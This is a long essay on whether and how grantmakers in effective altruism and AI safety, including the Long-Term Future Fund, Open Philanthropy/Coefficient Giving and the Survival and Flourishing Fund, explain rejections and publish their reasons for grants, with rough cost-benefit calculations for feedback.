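Another reply concerned the fund's size. Beckstead's team had taken some inspiration from Fast Grants, a programme that made quick decisions about science funding. A commenter noted that Fast Grants could run loosely because it was tiny compared with the US National Institutes of Health, which provided more than $40 billion a year. The Future Fund was becoming the largest funder in its field, so applicants it rejected without explanation had fewer places to find out more.

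### Zhang's argument

Zhang's *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) is the best-known argument for giving rejected applicants little feedback. Zhang wrote it partly because he thought Forum commenters misunderstood how grantmakers worked. Stein-Perlman's *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) still recommended it to new grantmakers above anything else.

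The argument starts from Zhang's view that the best grants are far better than marginal ones, and that grantmakers can see this before they make them. He quotes one grantmaker who thought the top tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. Another, Buck, credited the best quarter of grants with more than half of the total impact, which implies that they averaged at least three times as much as the rest. Stein-Perlman gives an example. If a grantmaker finds a new project worth ten times the funding bar and moves $1 million to it from a project at the bar, this creates $9 million of extra value. If the new project is worth only 1.5 times the bar, the gain is $500,000. On this view, a grantmaker with a spare hour should spend it looking for an outstanding project rather than on near misses.

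Grantmakers also have few spare hours. Everyone at the Long-Term Future Fund worked there part-time, usually on top of a demanding job, while applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. One reader asked why, if the work was so important, nobody did it full-time or hired more people. The philosopher Michael Plant suggested that if grantmakers agreed about the best projects, less busy people could make much the same choices and have time left for feedback. Zhang agreed that more people would help, and said funders were already lowering the bar for becoming a grantmaker. But he thought a funder with more staff time should still spend it on finding better grants or advising the best grantees. On this view, hiring alone would not bring feedback, because other uses of the time would always come first unless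 feedback led to very good projects. Science funders have better evidence on how often assessors agree.

Zhang would not be surprised if the Long-Term Future Fund immediately rejected more than half of its applications because they had no plausible way to improve the long-term future. When it rejects any of the others, he says, the reason is usually the applicant or their fit with the project. The applicant may lack ability, either in general or for this project, or the fund may have failed to find out how good they are. Someone with a poor research plan might be excellent at running an organisation, but grant applications aren't designed to reveal that, and giving career advice isn't a grantmaker's job.

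A commenter in the Future Fund discussion had faced the same difficulty at another grantmaker. The commenter had made structured estimates of how much good each project would do but decided not to show them to applicants. The applicants' competence was one of the main inputs, and sending someone a very low number would have been awkward. A few projects also scored so far above the rest that almost everyone else would have looked bad by comparison.

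Zhang's last premise is that short comments rarely change plans for the better. To change somebody's plans accurately, a grantmaker has to understand them well and probably talk to the person several times. A quick remark can also do harm if the applicant over-updates on it. Even a good conversation will rarely turn a rejected project into one of the best future grants. Stein-Perlman agrees that applicants may over-update, since projects try to please their funders and may misunderstand what the funders want, but thinks a grantmaker with good views should sometimes steer a project anyway.

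An exchange under Zhang's post shows what he had in mind. Vincent van der Holst said that EA grantmakers had rejected his organisation about four times without feedback, after perhaps 50 hours of work on the proposals. A reader, Charles He, looked at a public post about the project and told him bluntly that it was a poor pitch for a business that had no obvious advantage and promised little except donations if it became very successful. Van der Holst was grateful, but replied that he had written the post in about half an hour and that the real proposal answered most of these points. He asked to send his slides and arrange a call, since a proper answer to even this one comment would have taken a meeting.

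Zhang concluded from these premises that a grantmaker should rarely give detailed feedback, especially to people who did not get a grant. He disliked this conclusion. He enjoyed giving feedback, regarded it as a basic sign of respect, and had previously argued that organisations in the movement should give it to people who narrowly missed out on a job. But he thought a grantmaker who made fewer grants in order to write more feedback would be neglecting the main duty of the job.

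Zhang adds two caveats. First, the argument assumes that the grantmaker is reasonably good. He thinks bad grantmakers should mostly behave the same way, because spending longer on each application would not make them much better and their advice would probably be as poor as their decisions. They should learn from senior colleagues, community criticism and careful studies of how past grants turned out. Second, the argument assumes that the organisation or the whole movement is not badly wrong about what matters. Zhang thinks people discover that sort of mistake through research on priorities and past results, not by looking harder at individual applications.

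### Why a grantmaker may have no reason to write down

An organiser of AI safety events and research programmes learned from handling applications that how easily a grantmaker can explain a decision depends on the process. The organiser had often thought, like the many people who find Zhang's conclusion odd, that a grantmaker who has decided must know why and could write it down in a minute.

In what the organiser calls an evaluative process, everyone who meets a fixed standard gets in. The assessor spends most time on cases close to the line and must be able to say why someone failed before the assessment is finished, so giving feedback takes little extra work. In a competitive process, places are limited, and the assessor skims the applications for a few safe choices. One application may give an unfavourable impression that the assessor can't quite explain. The assessor doesn't need to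 work out whether that impression was fair, because plenty of similar candidates remain. Most of the other rejected applications did not stand out.

In the second case, a written reason would be something like "I had a bad feeling about you and did not check it." The assessor could invent a more respectable reason, but the applicant might then spend months fixing a problem that didn't affect the decision. The organiser would tell such applicants how strong the competition was and what the successful applicants had in common, whereas in an evaluative process the organiser would tell each person exactly why they failed.

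Grant rounds have features of both. A funding bar looks like a fixed standard but can move from one round to the next. The Future Fund had plenty of money and no set number of grants, so applicants were competing mainly for the attention of a small team that was trying to decide most cases within 14 days. Its staff probably had little to say about hundreds of quick rejections beyond "this is outside our areas" or "we saw no plausible case." They must have had far more to say about the borderline applications they had debated at length, and those applicants could have made the best use of it. Beckstead could imagine a partly standardised process for people who wanted feedback and had very nearly got a grant. Spending fifteen minutes on each of the 280 or so rejected applications with a first score of at least 6 would have taken about 70 hours, compared with about 408 hours for all 1,631.

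### What feedback would have to achieve

When the founder of EA Romania later complained about the lack of feedback, one reader objected that he had explained why more feedback would be nicer but hadn't quantified the benefits or drawbacks. Another suggested asking applicants how much of their chance of funding they would give up for brief or detailed comments, and asking grantmakers how much longer their work would take. Asking for numbers was fair, but Zhang's post doesn't estimate the hours either, and Rob didn't explain his figure of 30% to 50%.

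A rough calculation is possible for the 715 or so applications that the Long-Term Future Fund received but did not fund in 2023. Feedback repays the time if enough applicants improve their projects and then get funded. Suppose that each rejection takes t hours to explain and that an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth v dollars. An improved project receives a grant of C dollars and is worth k times the funding bar. Because the same money could otherwise have gone to a project at the bar, the gain is (k − 1) × C. The share of recipients who must improve this much, and would not have done so without the feedback, is therefore

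share = (t × v) ÷ ((k − 1) × C).

The number of rejections cancels out, so a large pile of applications makes feedback more expensive in total but no less worthwhile per letter.

We can set C to the fund's average grant, about $43,000. The value of an hour is harder to estimate. In its April 2019 round, the fund recommended $923,150 in grants after about 80 hours of work, or roughly $11,500 an hour. If those grants were on average worth a little over 1.4 times the bar, each hour produced about $5,000 more value than the same money would have produced at the bar.

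| Time per rejection | Total for 715 | Share who must improve, to 1.1 times the bar | To 1.5 times | To 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 hours | 10% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 15 minutes | 179 hours | 29% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 60 minutes | 715 hours | impossible | 23% | 5.8% |

If feedback took fifteen minutes per applicant, about 42 of the 715 applicants would have to turn a rejected project into one worth 1.5 times the bar to justify the time. Five minutes each would require only 14, while an hour each would require 166, which seems very unlikely given how many of the applications were hopeless. Zhang's standard of turning a rejection into a future top grant is therefore too strict for short feedback, since a few decent projects can justify the time. His conclusion is much more plausible for an hour of detailed comments.

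The result depends heavily on v. A marginal hour is probably worth less than the average one, since busy people drop their least valuable work first. At $1,000 an hour, every share in the table falls by four fifths. But if a grantmaker who searched for 200 hours would find one extra project like Stein-Perlman's, with a gain of $9 million, an hour would be worth $45,000. Even five-minute notes would then be worthwhile only if at least 17% of recipients reached 1.5 times the bar. On that assumption, grantmakers should write very few rejection letters of any kind. Assessing revised applications also takes time. At 48 minutes each, the 2019 average, this raises the 5.8% in the table to about 7%, and applications resubmitted without improvement would raise it further.

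Rob's guess can also be checked against the 2019 figures. The fund turned down about 77 applications in that round, so spending fifteen more minutes on each would have taken about 19 hours. If total time were fixed and grants fell in proportion, applicants' chances would have dropped by about a fifth. Five minutes each would have cut them by about 7%. To reach Rob's 30% to 50%, the managers would have had to add 27 to 62 minutes per rejection. His estimate is reasonable for the written critiques he was arguing against, but far too high for the short reasons Khorton wanted.

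Feedback can also save grantmakers time. Van der Holst planned to apply again and expected another rejection. He said that if he knew the reason, he might not reapply or might send something better, and either would save the grantmaker work. If an application takes 48 minutes to assess, five-minute notes would save about as much time as they take to write when one recipient in ten decides not to reapply. But the weakest proposals take only a few minutes to reject, so most of this saving would have to come from applications that looked serious but had little chance.

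His own time counts as well. Fifty hours for four applications is about 12.5 hours each, 150 times as long as it takes to write a five-minute note. If an applicant's hour were worth as much as a grantmaker's, the note would be worthwhile if it spared one recipient in 150 from writing another proposal. If the applicant's hour were worth $50 and the grantmaker's $5,000, it would have to spare two thirds of recipients. Grantmakers and applicants can therefore disagree about whether feedback is worthwhile even if they agree on how long it takes.

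### Two sentences instead of a critique

Zhang argued against detailed feedback, but many of his critics wanted only a sentence or two. One suggested telling applicants whether the fund thought the project might do harm, had found the application confusing, or had left the decision to a better-placed funder. Applicants would respond differently to each of these reasons, and a grantmaker could give any of them without understanding the whole plan.

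Zhang replied that the most common reason for rejection was still the applicant. Another commenter suggested ways to say that too, such as telling applicants that they lacked expertise in the subject. Someone else thought it would be hard to say such things without being insulting. Buck thought the main drawback of giving feedback was the risk of making people angry. A funder could reduce that risk by choosing words carefully and showing them to colleagues, but this takes time, and an offended applicant might still insult the grantmaker to everyone they met for the next five years. Van der Holst answered that giving no feedback can be insulting too.

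Given Buck's point, a note about somebody's competence may take longer than the five minutes in the table. His point does not apply to a note saying that an application is confusing or belongs with another funder. The risk of over-updating also seems less serious for such short messages. David Reinstein, an economist, argued that applicants don't need to change their plans dramatically after a comment, that they can treat it as one more piece of information, and that they may know something the grantmaker does not. He also wanted them to be able to reply briefly.

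People draw conclusions from silence too. Zhang often heard that the Long-Term Future Fund did not support work in some area or country, which was rarely true. Usually the fund had rejected particular people or received no applications of that kind, and others had taken this for a rule. He urged readers to apply even if the fund had turned down others in their field. Telling the rejected applicants that their subject was fine might have prevented the rumour, but it would also have told them that they were probably rejected for personal reasons.

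Uncertainty does the most damage when people are also told "when in doubt, apply". One commenter described applicants as exploring "a very dark space". They don't know when to give up, how seriously to prepare a backup plan, or whether to change a few details or start again. Applicants with no real chance may keep rewriting the same proposal for one funder after another.

Zhang doubted that people applied too often, and the averages support his view. With a 22% chance of a $43,000 grant, 12 and a half hours of work bring in about $760 an hour in expected funding. This exaggerates the benefit, because the grantee has to do the project and give up other work, but applying is still well worth the time on average. Someone with a 0.5% chance can expect only about $17 an hour. General advice to apply can therefore be right for most serious applicants and still waste a lot of time for people far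 below the bar, who can't tell from a form rejection how low their chances are.

### Respect and morale

*Grantmakers should give more feedback*, a complaint by EA Romania's founder, argues that feedback matters for more than the next application. It compares silence to a puzzle in which someone can save either a child or a Picasso from a burning building. Selling the painting would pay for charities that could save many children, and he was surprised to meet people in the movement who would really take it. He thinks taking the painting might be right in an imaginary case with no further consequences, but that a movement which behaved this way would repel people. Refusing feedback seems to him a mild version of the same mistake. It saves time in each case, but as a general policy it signals to people that their effort does not matter.

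This argument rests on consequences, not on valuing an applicant's feelings above other people's lives. Zhang wrote that grants exist to help people and animals, and that how applicants or grantmakers feel is not what counts in the end. Those beneficiaries also lose if promising applicants leave the field because of how funders treat them. In the formula above, keeping one good researcher in the field could easily be worth more than improving one proposal.

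It is unclear how often this happens. The founder had talked to several people who felt disrespected after repeated rejections, but he admitted that they might not be typical. He also cited an early organiser in Birmingham who drifted away from the movement after years of failing to get a job in it, but the rejection itself may have been the reason. A harsh explanation could also drive people away. One rejected Future Fund applicant still called the basic design of the programme "awesome", praised its quick decisions and low bureaucracy, and hoped that assessing the applications had not made the staff miserable.

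Some applicants want other things more than they want reasons for a rejection. In *Uncommon career advice*, a person who had lived on AI safety grants compares losing one to being "fired by someone I have never met". *Uncommon career advice* proposes a firm date for the decision, even if this makes the average wait longer. Zhang also put faster decisions ahead of feedback, so the two sides agree on part of what respect requires.

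The problem has since spread well beyond grants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports that fellowships and courses have far more applicants than places, and argues that every organisation should at least send a rejection letter suggesting other opportunities and ways to improve. Everyone can receive the same letter, which avoids most of the drawbacks Zhang described, but such a letter can't explain what was wrong with a particular application.

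When funders give no written feedback, some applicants still find out why they were rejected. Van der Holst got more feedback at a conference, including from some of the grantmakers who had turned him down. One reader of Zhang's post suggested approaching grantmakers at conferences. Another did not want to be "ambushed" there by people who were annoyed about a rejection or trying to talk their way into a grant. A third thought applicants should ask other knowledgeable people instead, and had recently received such a request. These routes help people who already have contacts or can travel to the right events.

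### Accountability

Zhang writes that grantmakers should see themselves as stewards of money that "belongs to the world". Stewards normally have to account for the money, although it is less obvious that they owe an account to each unsuccessful applicant. Zhang also allows that some funders could openly specialise in fair procedures if enough applicants cared about them.

EA Romania's founder went further and proposed that people in the movement vote on whether more feedback would do good in the long run. Since nobody could know the answer, he wanted to trust the wisdom of crowds. He had worked in the secular humanist movement, whose members can vote out leaders who ignore their complaints, and he saw no equivalent in effective altruism.

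A vote would give funders a reason to listen, but it would be a poor way to judge whether feedback is worth the time it takes. Applicants know how getting no explanation affects them, and grantmakers know what else they could do with the time, but few voters would know both. Voters who expected to apply would also benefit from feedback without having to write any. Donors could take their money elsewhere if they disliked the result. The case for publishing reasons is stronger than the case for a vote, because outsiders can point out a mistake without having any power over the decision.

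This is also the best answer to Zhang's correct caveat that a bad grantmaker's advice would not help applicants much. The written reason would still help somebody notice that the grantmaker was bad. In 2019 the EA Hotel's founder could correct a false belief about press coverage only because Habryka had published it. Two of the three ways Zhang expects grantmakers to learn, criticism from the community and advice from senior colleagues, work better when those people can read the grantmaker's reasons.

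The third, looking back at past grants, misses good projects that never got money. To address this, a commenter on the Future Fund's update suggested that the fund score its applications and, a few years later, compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should have been similar at the start, so a later difference would show what the money had achieved. The fund could even fund some projects at random. Either method would require it to keep track of people it had rejected, and would give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

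In May 2022 Beckstead asked readers to report grants that had been serious mistakes. He mainly wanted to hear about problems that people could notice "without doing a fancy calculation". One reader replied that this was difficult because the fund had not published many of its grants. Another asked for the estimates behind the grants, since critics would otherwise have to reconstruct the fund's reasoning and might get it wrong. Beckstead said that staff made such estimates for only a minority of decisions, mostly when they disagreed. The fund published many of its grants that summer, but readers still had no way to report good projects it had turned down.

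A commenter in the same discussion asked whether it had been a mistake to put FTX's name on the fund so prominently, because a scandal at the company could damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund answered. FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid reports that it had used customers' money for risky bets, and the fund's whole team resigned. Individual feedback to applicants would not have revealed this danger, which fits Zhang's second caveat, but the commenter had raised it publicly six months earlier. Beckstead had said the team would reconsider giving feedback at its next open call, but because of the collapse the fund never held one.

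## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: what it publishes and what it withholds

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, once published an in-depth write-up of most grants it made. It grew out of GiveWell, which wants donors to be able to check its charity recommendations, and it kept much of that openness. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* describes a hope that philanthropists would share their "research, reasoning, results and mistakes" so that others could learn from them. The commitment covered the grants Open Philanthropy made but not the applicants it turned down.

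Even then, staff sometimes skipped a write-up to save time, or because the grantee was uncomfortable with what staff wanted to publish. They hoped to do this often enough that a missing write-up would not look extremely unusual. Otherwise, readers would wonder what was wrong with a grant that lacked one.

### Why it stopped explaining every grant

In September 2016 the organisation stopped treating a detailed write-up as the default. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who was then its executive director, gave the reasons in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016). The arguments behind its grants had become much harder to explain. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for a philanthropist had taken him more than 70 hours, plus many colleagues' time, and still gave only an outline. Since general readers could not see the whole case, they rarely sent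 useful criticism, and the organisation relied on specialists instead.

Controversy was another reason. If a funder explains a policy grantee's plans, the grantee's opponents can prepare for them. Staff might face harassment, or readers might misunderstand the reasoning and think worse of the organisation. Karnofsky gave the example of AI work, which some people would see as alarmist and hostile to technology and others as obsessed with technology.

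The organisation's program officers had also stopped writing a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. They now wrote only the internal version, and other staff prepared the public one. This saved the program officers time and probably let them be franker, but it meant that every public write-up was extra work with no internal use.

Karnofsky's reasons are mainly reasons against publishing. A private email to a rejected applicant gives a grantee's opponents little they can use against the grantee, and it doesn't have to persuade a general audience. Only his concern about staff time applies about as strongly to private feedback.

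Karnofsky still promised detailed write-ups of many grants, a database of nearly all of them, and annual reviews. The organisation would also share more with particular people when it had a reason to and trusted them to keep the information confidential. It would use the word "transparency" less, because that suggested the organisation explained everything.

In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with experts and even wrote about the possible downsides of new hires, but that such "radical transparency didn't scale well". It says openness is still one of its values, but no longer "the centerpiece of our identity".

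### A grant with its reasons attached

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy published a long account of the decision because people found MIRI hard to assess and donors would want a frank opinion. It had decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, so the account also explains a partial rejection.

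MIRI submitted five recent papers or results that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from its Agent Foundations programme, which does theoretical work on how to design AI systems that reason reliably. Two technical advisers reviewed each of the first four, and Open Philanthropy commissioned more reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI presented the fifth result in person because it wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. He and the other decision makers then discussed everything with the advisers for a day.

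Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the clear exception of one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against its research, since good research would have received them too. Open Philanthropy published the prediction alongside its own verdict, which let readers decide how much to trust the reviews.

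Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving MIRI some money anyway. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about related questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI was early to describe the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and it was likely to bring more researchers into the field. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, which justified part of the money. Open Philanthropy also listed three points against MIRI: undiplomatic communication that may have put mainstream researchers off the subject, some unprofessional behaviour, and very little experience with machine learning.

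Open Philanthropy thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude. It also told MIRI that renewal after one year was likely, but that after two years MIRI would probably need a stronger case for its theoretical research, impressive results from its newer machine-learning work, or some other new benefit.

Open Philanthropy left the detailed technical argument out of the account and planned to add it later. It published anonymised reviews of the three finished papers, though one of the four advisers had not given permission to include theirs.

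The work was also useful for later grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount, and referred readers to the earlier reservations. In 2019, when Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups.

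### A much larger grant in three sentences

In September 2025 the organisation recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems trustworthy. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the roughly 70-word public description. One sentence lists what the money is for, including a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. The other two describe FAR.AI's work, mention an earlier grant and name the focus area.

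This grant was 57 times as large as MIRI's, but the description doesn't mention any reservations, how the funder assessed the grant, what other amounts it considered or any conditions for renewal. An applicant can learn from it that the funder likes FAR.AI, but not why. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* has an even shorter example, two sentences covering two grants totalling $1,167,513 for "work on AI policy".

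MIRI's write-up was unusually long even in 2016, so the choice of example accounts for part of the contrast. But short descriptions are now the policy. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, written for grantees, says that by default the website gives basic information about each grant, with its purpose and a broad rationale. In FAR.AI's case, the rationale is little more than the focus area. Grantees can ask to see a draft but do not usually get one. Under the earlier procedure in Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, communications staff drafted the text, and the grant's investigator approved it and could send it to the grantee.

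Coefficient Giving does not publish some grants. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes these as rare cases in which publicity could endanger a grantee, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective. When Manifund compiled its funder bulletin from the public entries, it did not know the total value of the unpublished grants.

Staff time seems a weak reason for saying so little about the largest grants. Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year comes to about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, a grantmaker who spent a full day writing a public explanation could have moved about $120,000 in that time. This is more than many small grants, but only 0.4% of FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant. Even Karnofsky's 70 hours would come to less than 4%. Detailed write-ups may take too much time across hundreds of small grants, but for a grant this large, controversy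 and the wish to speak freely inside the organisation are better explanations.

### What the calls for proposals promise

The AI governance call, like the one for technical AI safety research, began with a short form, on which Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour. It aimed to answer everyone within three weeks and most people within one. Those who got through filled in a longer form, which took two to six hours, and could expect another answer within three weeks. Successful applicants met the grant investigator only after this second stage, and could then develop the proposal in discussion.

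The call warned applicants that they would not get feedback on the first form "in most instances", because staff expected many submissions and wanted to focus on the most promising ones and reply quickly. This is easier to accept because the form is short. A rejected applicant has lost about an hour, and a grantmaker may not have much to say about an hour's work.

The call did tell applicants that staff would first look at whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk, and at the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. Cost and project risks mattered mostly later. An applicant rejected on the first form can therefore guess that a smaller budget would probably not have helped, but can't tell whether the problem was the plan or their own record or judgement. Staff had no fixed number of grants to give and intended to fund or recommend whatever was above their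 bar. In principle, this makes a rejection easier to explain than in a contest for limited places.

A rejection was also hard to interpret because Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, was only one possible funder. With the applicant's permission, staff could show a proposal to more than 20 other donors. A rejected applicant could not tell whether Coefficient disliked the project, whether Good Ventures would not fund it, or whether other donors had seen it.

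Applicants for capacity-building grants, which fund training, events and other support for the field, had to wait longer. In 2024 Open Philanthropy aimed to answer them within six or eight weeks, depending on the programme. A later listing, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, tells applicants to expect most decisions within three months. Staff time is clearly short. The technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing by the research training programme MATS, offers fellows work as junior grantmakers, which includes processing incoming proposals.

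Coefficient closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 and explained publicly that it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves. Applicants therefore at least know that the closure was not a judgement on their work. Coefficient expects to open more such calls but has not decided when.

### The withdrawals of 2024

The organisation's most disputed omission concerned whole areas of work. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, not enter new causes in the near term. The exits came to less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that engaging with each cause took its leaders a lot of time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It also wrote that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did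 not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

That last assurance helped other donors, who might otherwise have thought the best-informed funder had found something wrong with these projects. But Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and apologised to the affected grantees, whom the organisation had already told. He gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern as one example of a possible new area that Good Ventures would not fund. When readers asked for the full list, other commenters pieced one together from what they had heard.

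In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a later Forum discussion, someone from the research group Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had supported much of the group's recent work. Another donor had promised to sustain the group's insect welfare work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The same person thought the group had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative.

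In AI safety, the argument was mostly about politics and reputation. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre. The head of another organisation replied, "This is false", without giving evidence. Someone suggested a Norwegian think tank as a counterexample, and Habryka objected that Norwegian politics were irrelevant. One participant asked a language model to look for right-leaning recipients in a spreadsheet of the 2024 grants. Another found a 2021 grant to a centre at the American Conservative Union. Someone from Manifund speculated that Open Philanthropy saw Manifund and its sister organisations as a reputational risk because of the speakers they had invited to a conference.

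In late 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy had declined to fund something were wrong, and that it often declined good work because someone else was better placed to support it. He added that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work to several funders. A reader asked whether it was significant that he had not listed Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than rumoured, and that the main shortage was of promising projects, not money.

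Habryka was therefore partly right about the rumour, which others had wrongly dismissed altogether. An applicant could find this out only by reading a long forum argument.

Habryka gave his fuller account in the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, arguing that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, even a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out.

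One commenter thought this oversimplified Moskovitz's motives and quoted his comments under the original announcement. Moskovitz had written that "PR risk" was too narrow a description because each area also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He also felt responsible for what his money supported. Habryka replied that much of his own explanation was close to what Moskovitz had said. Moskovitz's comments explain the decision better than the official statement does, but he has since deleted his Forum account, and they now appear as anonymous.

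### Why silence from a dominant funder matters more

Suppose a funder provides a share s of the field's money, and an applicant thinks there is a probability p that it will refuse work on some topic. The share of money the applicant can expect to be open to that topic then falls by p × s. Coefficient provides about 54% of the money, so a rumour that is as likely to be true as false lowers the expected share by 27 percentage points. The same rumour about Manifund, which provides about 0.4%, lowers it by 0.2 points. An applicant who believes a false rumour about Coefficient may therefore give up a project that it would have funded, but loses very little by believing one about Manifund.

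People can also drop work because of signals the funder did not mean to send. Habryka had been developing Lightspeed Grants, a system to help more donors fund this field. He said he stopped largely because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He had also felt discouraged from such work for years, mostly by chance conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff. He accepted that they could reasonably think another donor should pay for it. But if he read them correctly, those conversations helped to end a project that might have made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy.

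There is less evidence that applicants imitate past grantees, though they have good reason to. In its governance call, the funder told applicants that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their chances. It also said that many strong applicants would disagree with most of its staff, but a short grant description gives readers little reason to believe this. The MIRI write-up gives them more reason, because in it the funder explains why it supported an approach it doubted. Someone with an unusual research plan could learn more from that write-up than from many short entries like FAR.AI's.

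*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises Open Philanthropy's "really nice transparency" but says many people in the field are confused and concerned about its priorities. The organisation publishes far more than most funders about where its money goes, but applicants mostly want to know what it would refuse. The reviewer suggested a list of projects that its grantmakers would like to support but Moskovitz would not, so that other donors could fund them.

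Moskovitz had already explained why he would not want to publish such details. He expected people to use any further information against him and wrote, "So I'll choose to be less legible instead." He had some reason to expect this, since critics in San Francisco had blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the attorney. A public statement helped only a little. A list of vetoed projects would start a new argument about every entry and publicize disagreements between the donor and the staff who advise him. A donor who expected that might give his advisers less freedom.

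The funder's size also gives it reason to be careful with criticism. If a small fund had compared MIRI's output to that of an unsupervised graduate student, other donors might have ignored it. The same comparison from the field's largest funder could drive donors away from an organisation that the funder still thought worth supporting. A rejected applicant would be even worse off, with no grant to offset the harm. Private feedback is therefore safer than public criticism, although the applicant may still give it too much weight.

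The organisation can also help projects without publishing anything. Muehlhauser reported that it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to catastrophic-risk work within a year, including some to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. A private introduction helped those groups more than a public explanation would have. But Coefficient's staff recommend only projects they like, so this doesn't help an applicant they have misjudged.

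These objections are weak reasons for a funder not to name the areas it has closed. Naming them takes a few minutes, criticises nobody and requires no opinion about any applicant. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees, and readers worked out most of the list on their own, with some errors and a good deal of suspicion. Publishing the list would have drawn complaints, but people complained anyway.

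A list also has to be kept up to date. In October 2025, Berger wrote in a comment under the 2024 announcement that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects. A researcher who had given up on digital minds a year earlier could easily miss that comment.

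## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons: written evaluations and who may read them

Many funders would have to write an explanation from scratch to send one to a rejected applicant. In an S-process round, evaluators write down their opinions of the projects for the donors and other evaluators to read before anyone decides on a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has worked this way for years, and Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, has adapted the method for a wider group of donors. Both accumulate many written opinions about applicants that the applicants mostly cannot read.

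### How the S-process divides the money

An SFF recommender draws a curve for each project instead of proposing a grant of a particular size. The curve shows how valuable another dollar would be once the project has, say, $50,000 or $500,000. It usually slopes down because the first money pays for the most important work. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the recommenders then take turns giving to whichever project they value most at that point. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has been a recommender in four SFF rounds, the first in 2021.

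Donors rank the evaluators in much the same way. In an example from Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a funder who trusts Alice most gives through her until her next recommendation looks only as good as Bob's, then gives through both. An evaluator's budget therefore depends on how many donors trust that evaluator and how strongly.

Habryka's version has an explicit rule that two people who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 this way and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

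Suppose that donors have given Ana a budget of $120,000 and Ben $60,000, and that a training course and a research lab have applied. Ana rates the first dollar to the course at 12 points and to the lab at 9. Ben rates them at 6 and 12. Each rating drops by one point for every $10,000 the project receives, from anyone. Both budgets run out once the evaluators have funded everything they rate above 3 points per dollar. Ana therefore wants the course to have $90,000 and the lab $60,000, while Ben wants them to have $30,000 and $90,000. Since Ana's budget is twice Ben's, she pays two thirds of the funding they both want a project to have.

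| Part of the bill | Who wants it | Ana pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, first $30,000 | both | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Course, next $60,000 | Ana | $60,000 | $0 |
| Lab, first $60,000 | both | $40,000 | $20,000 |
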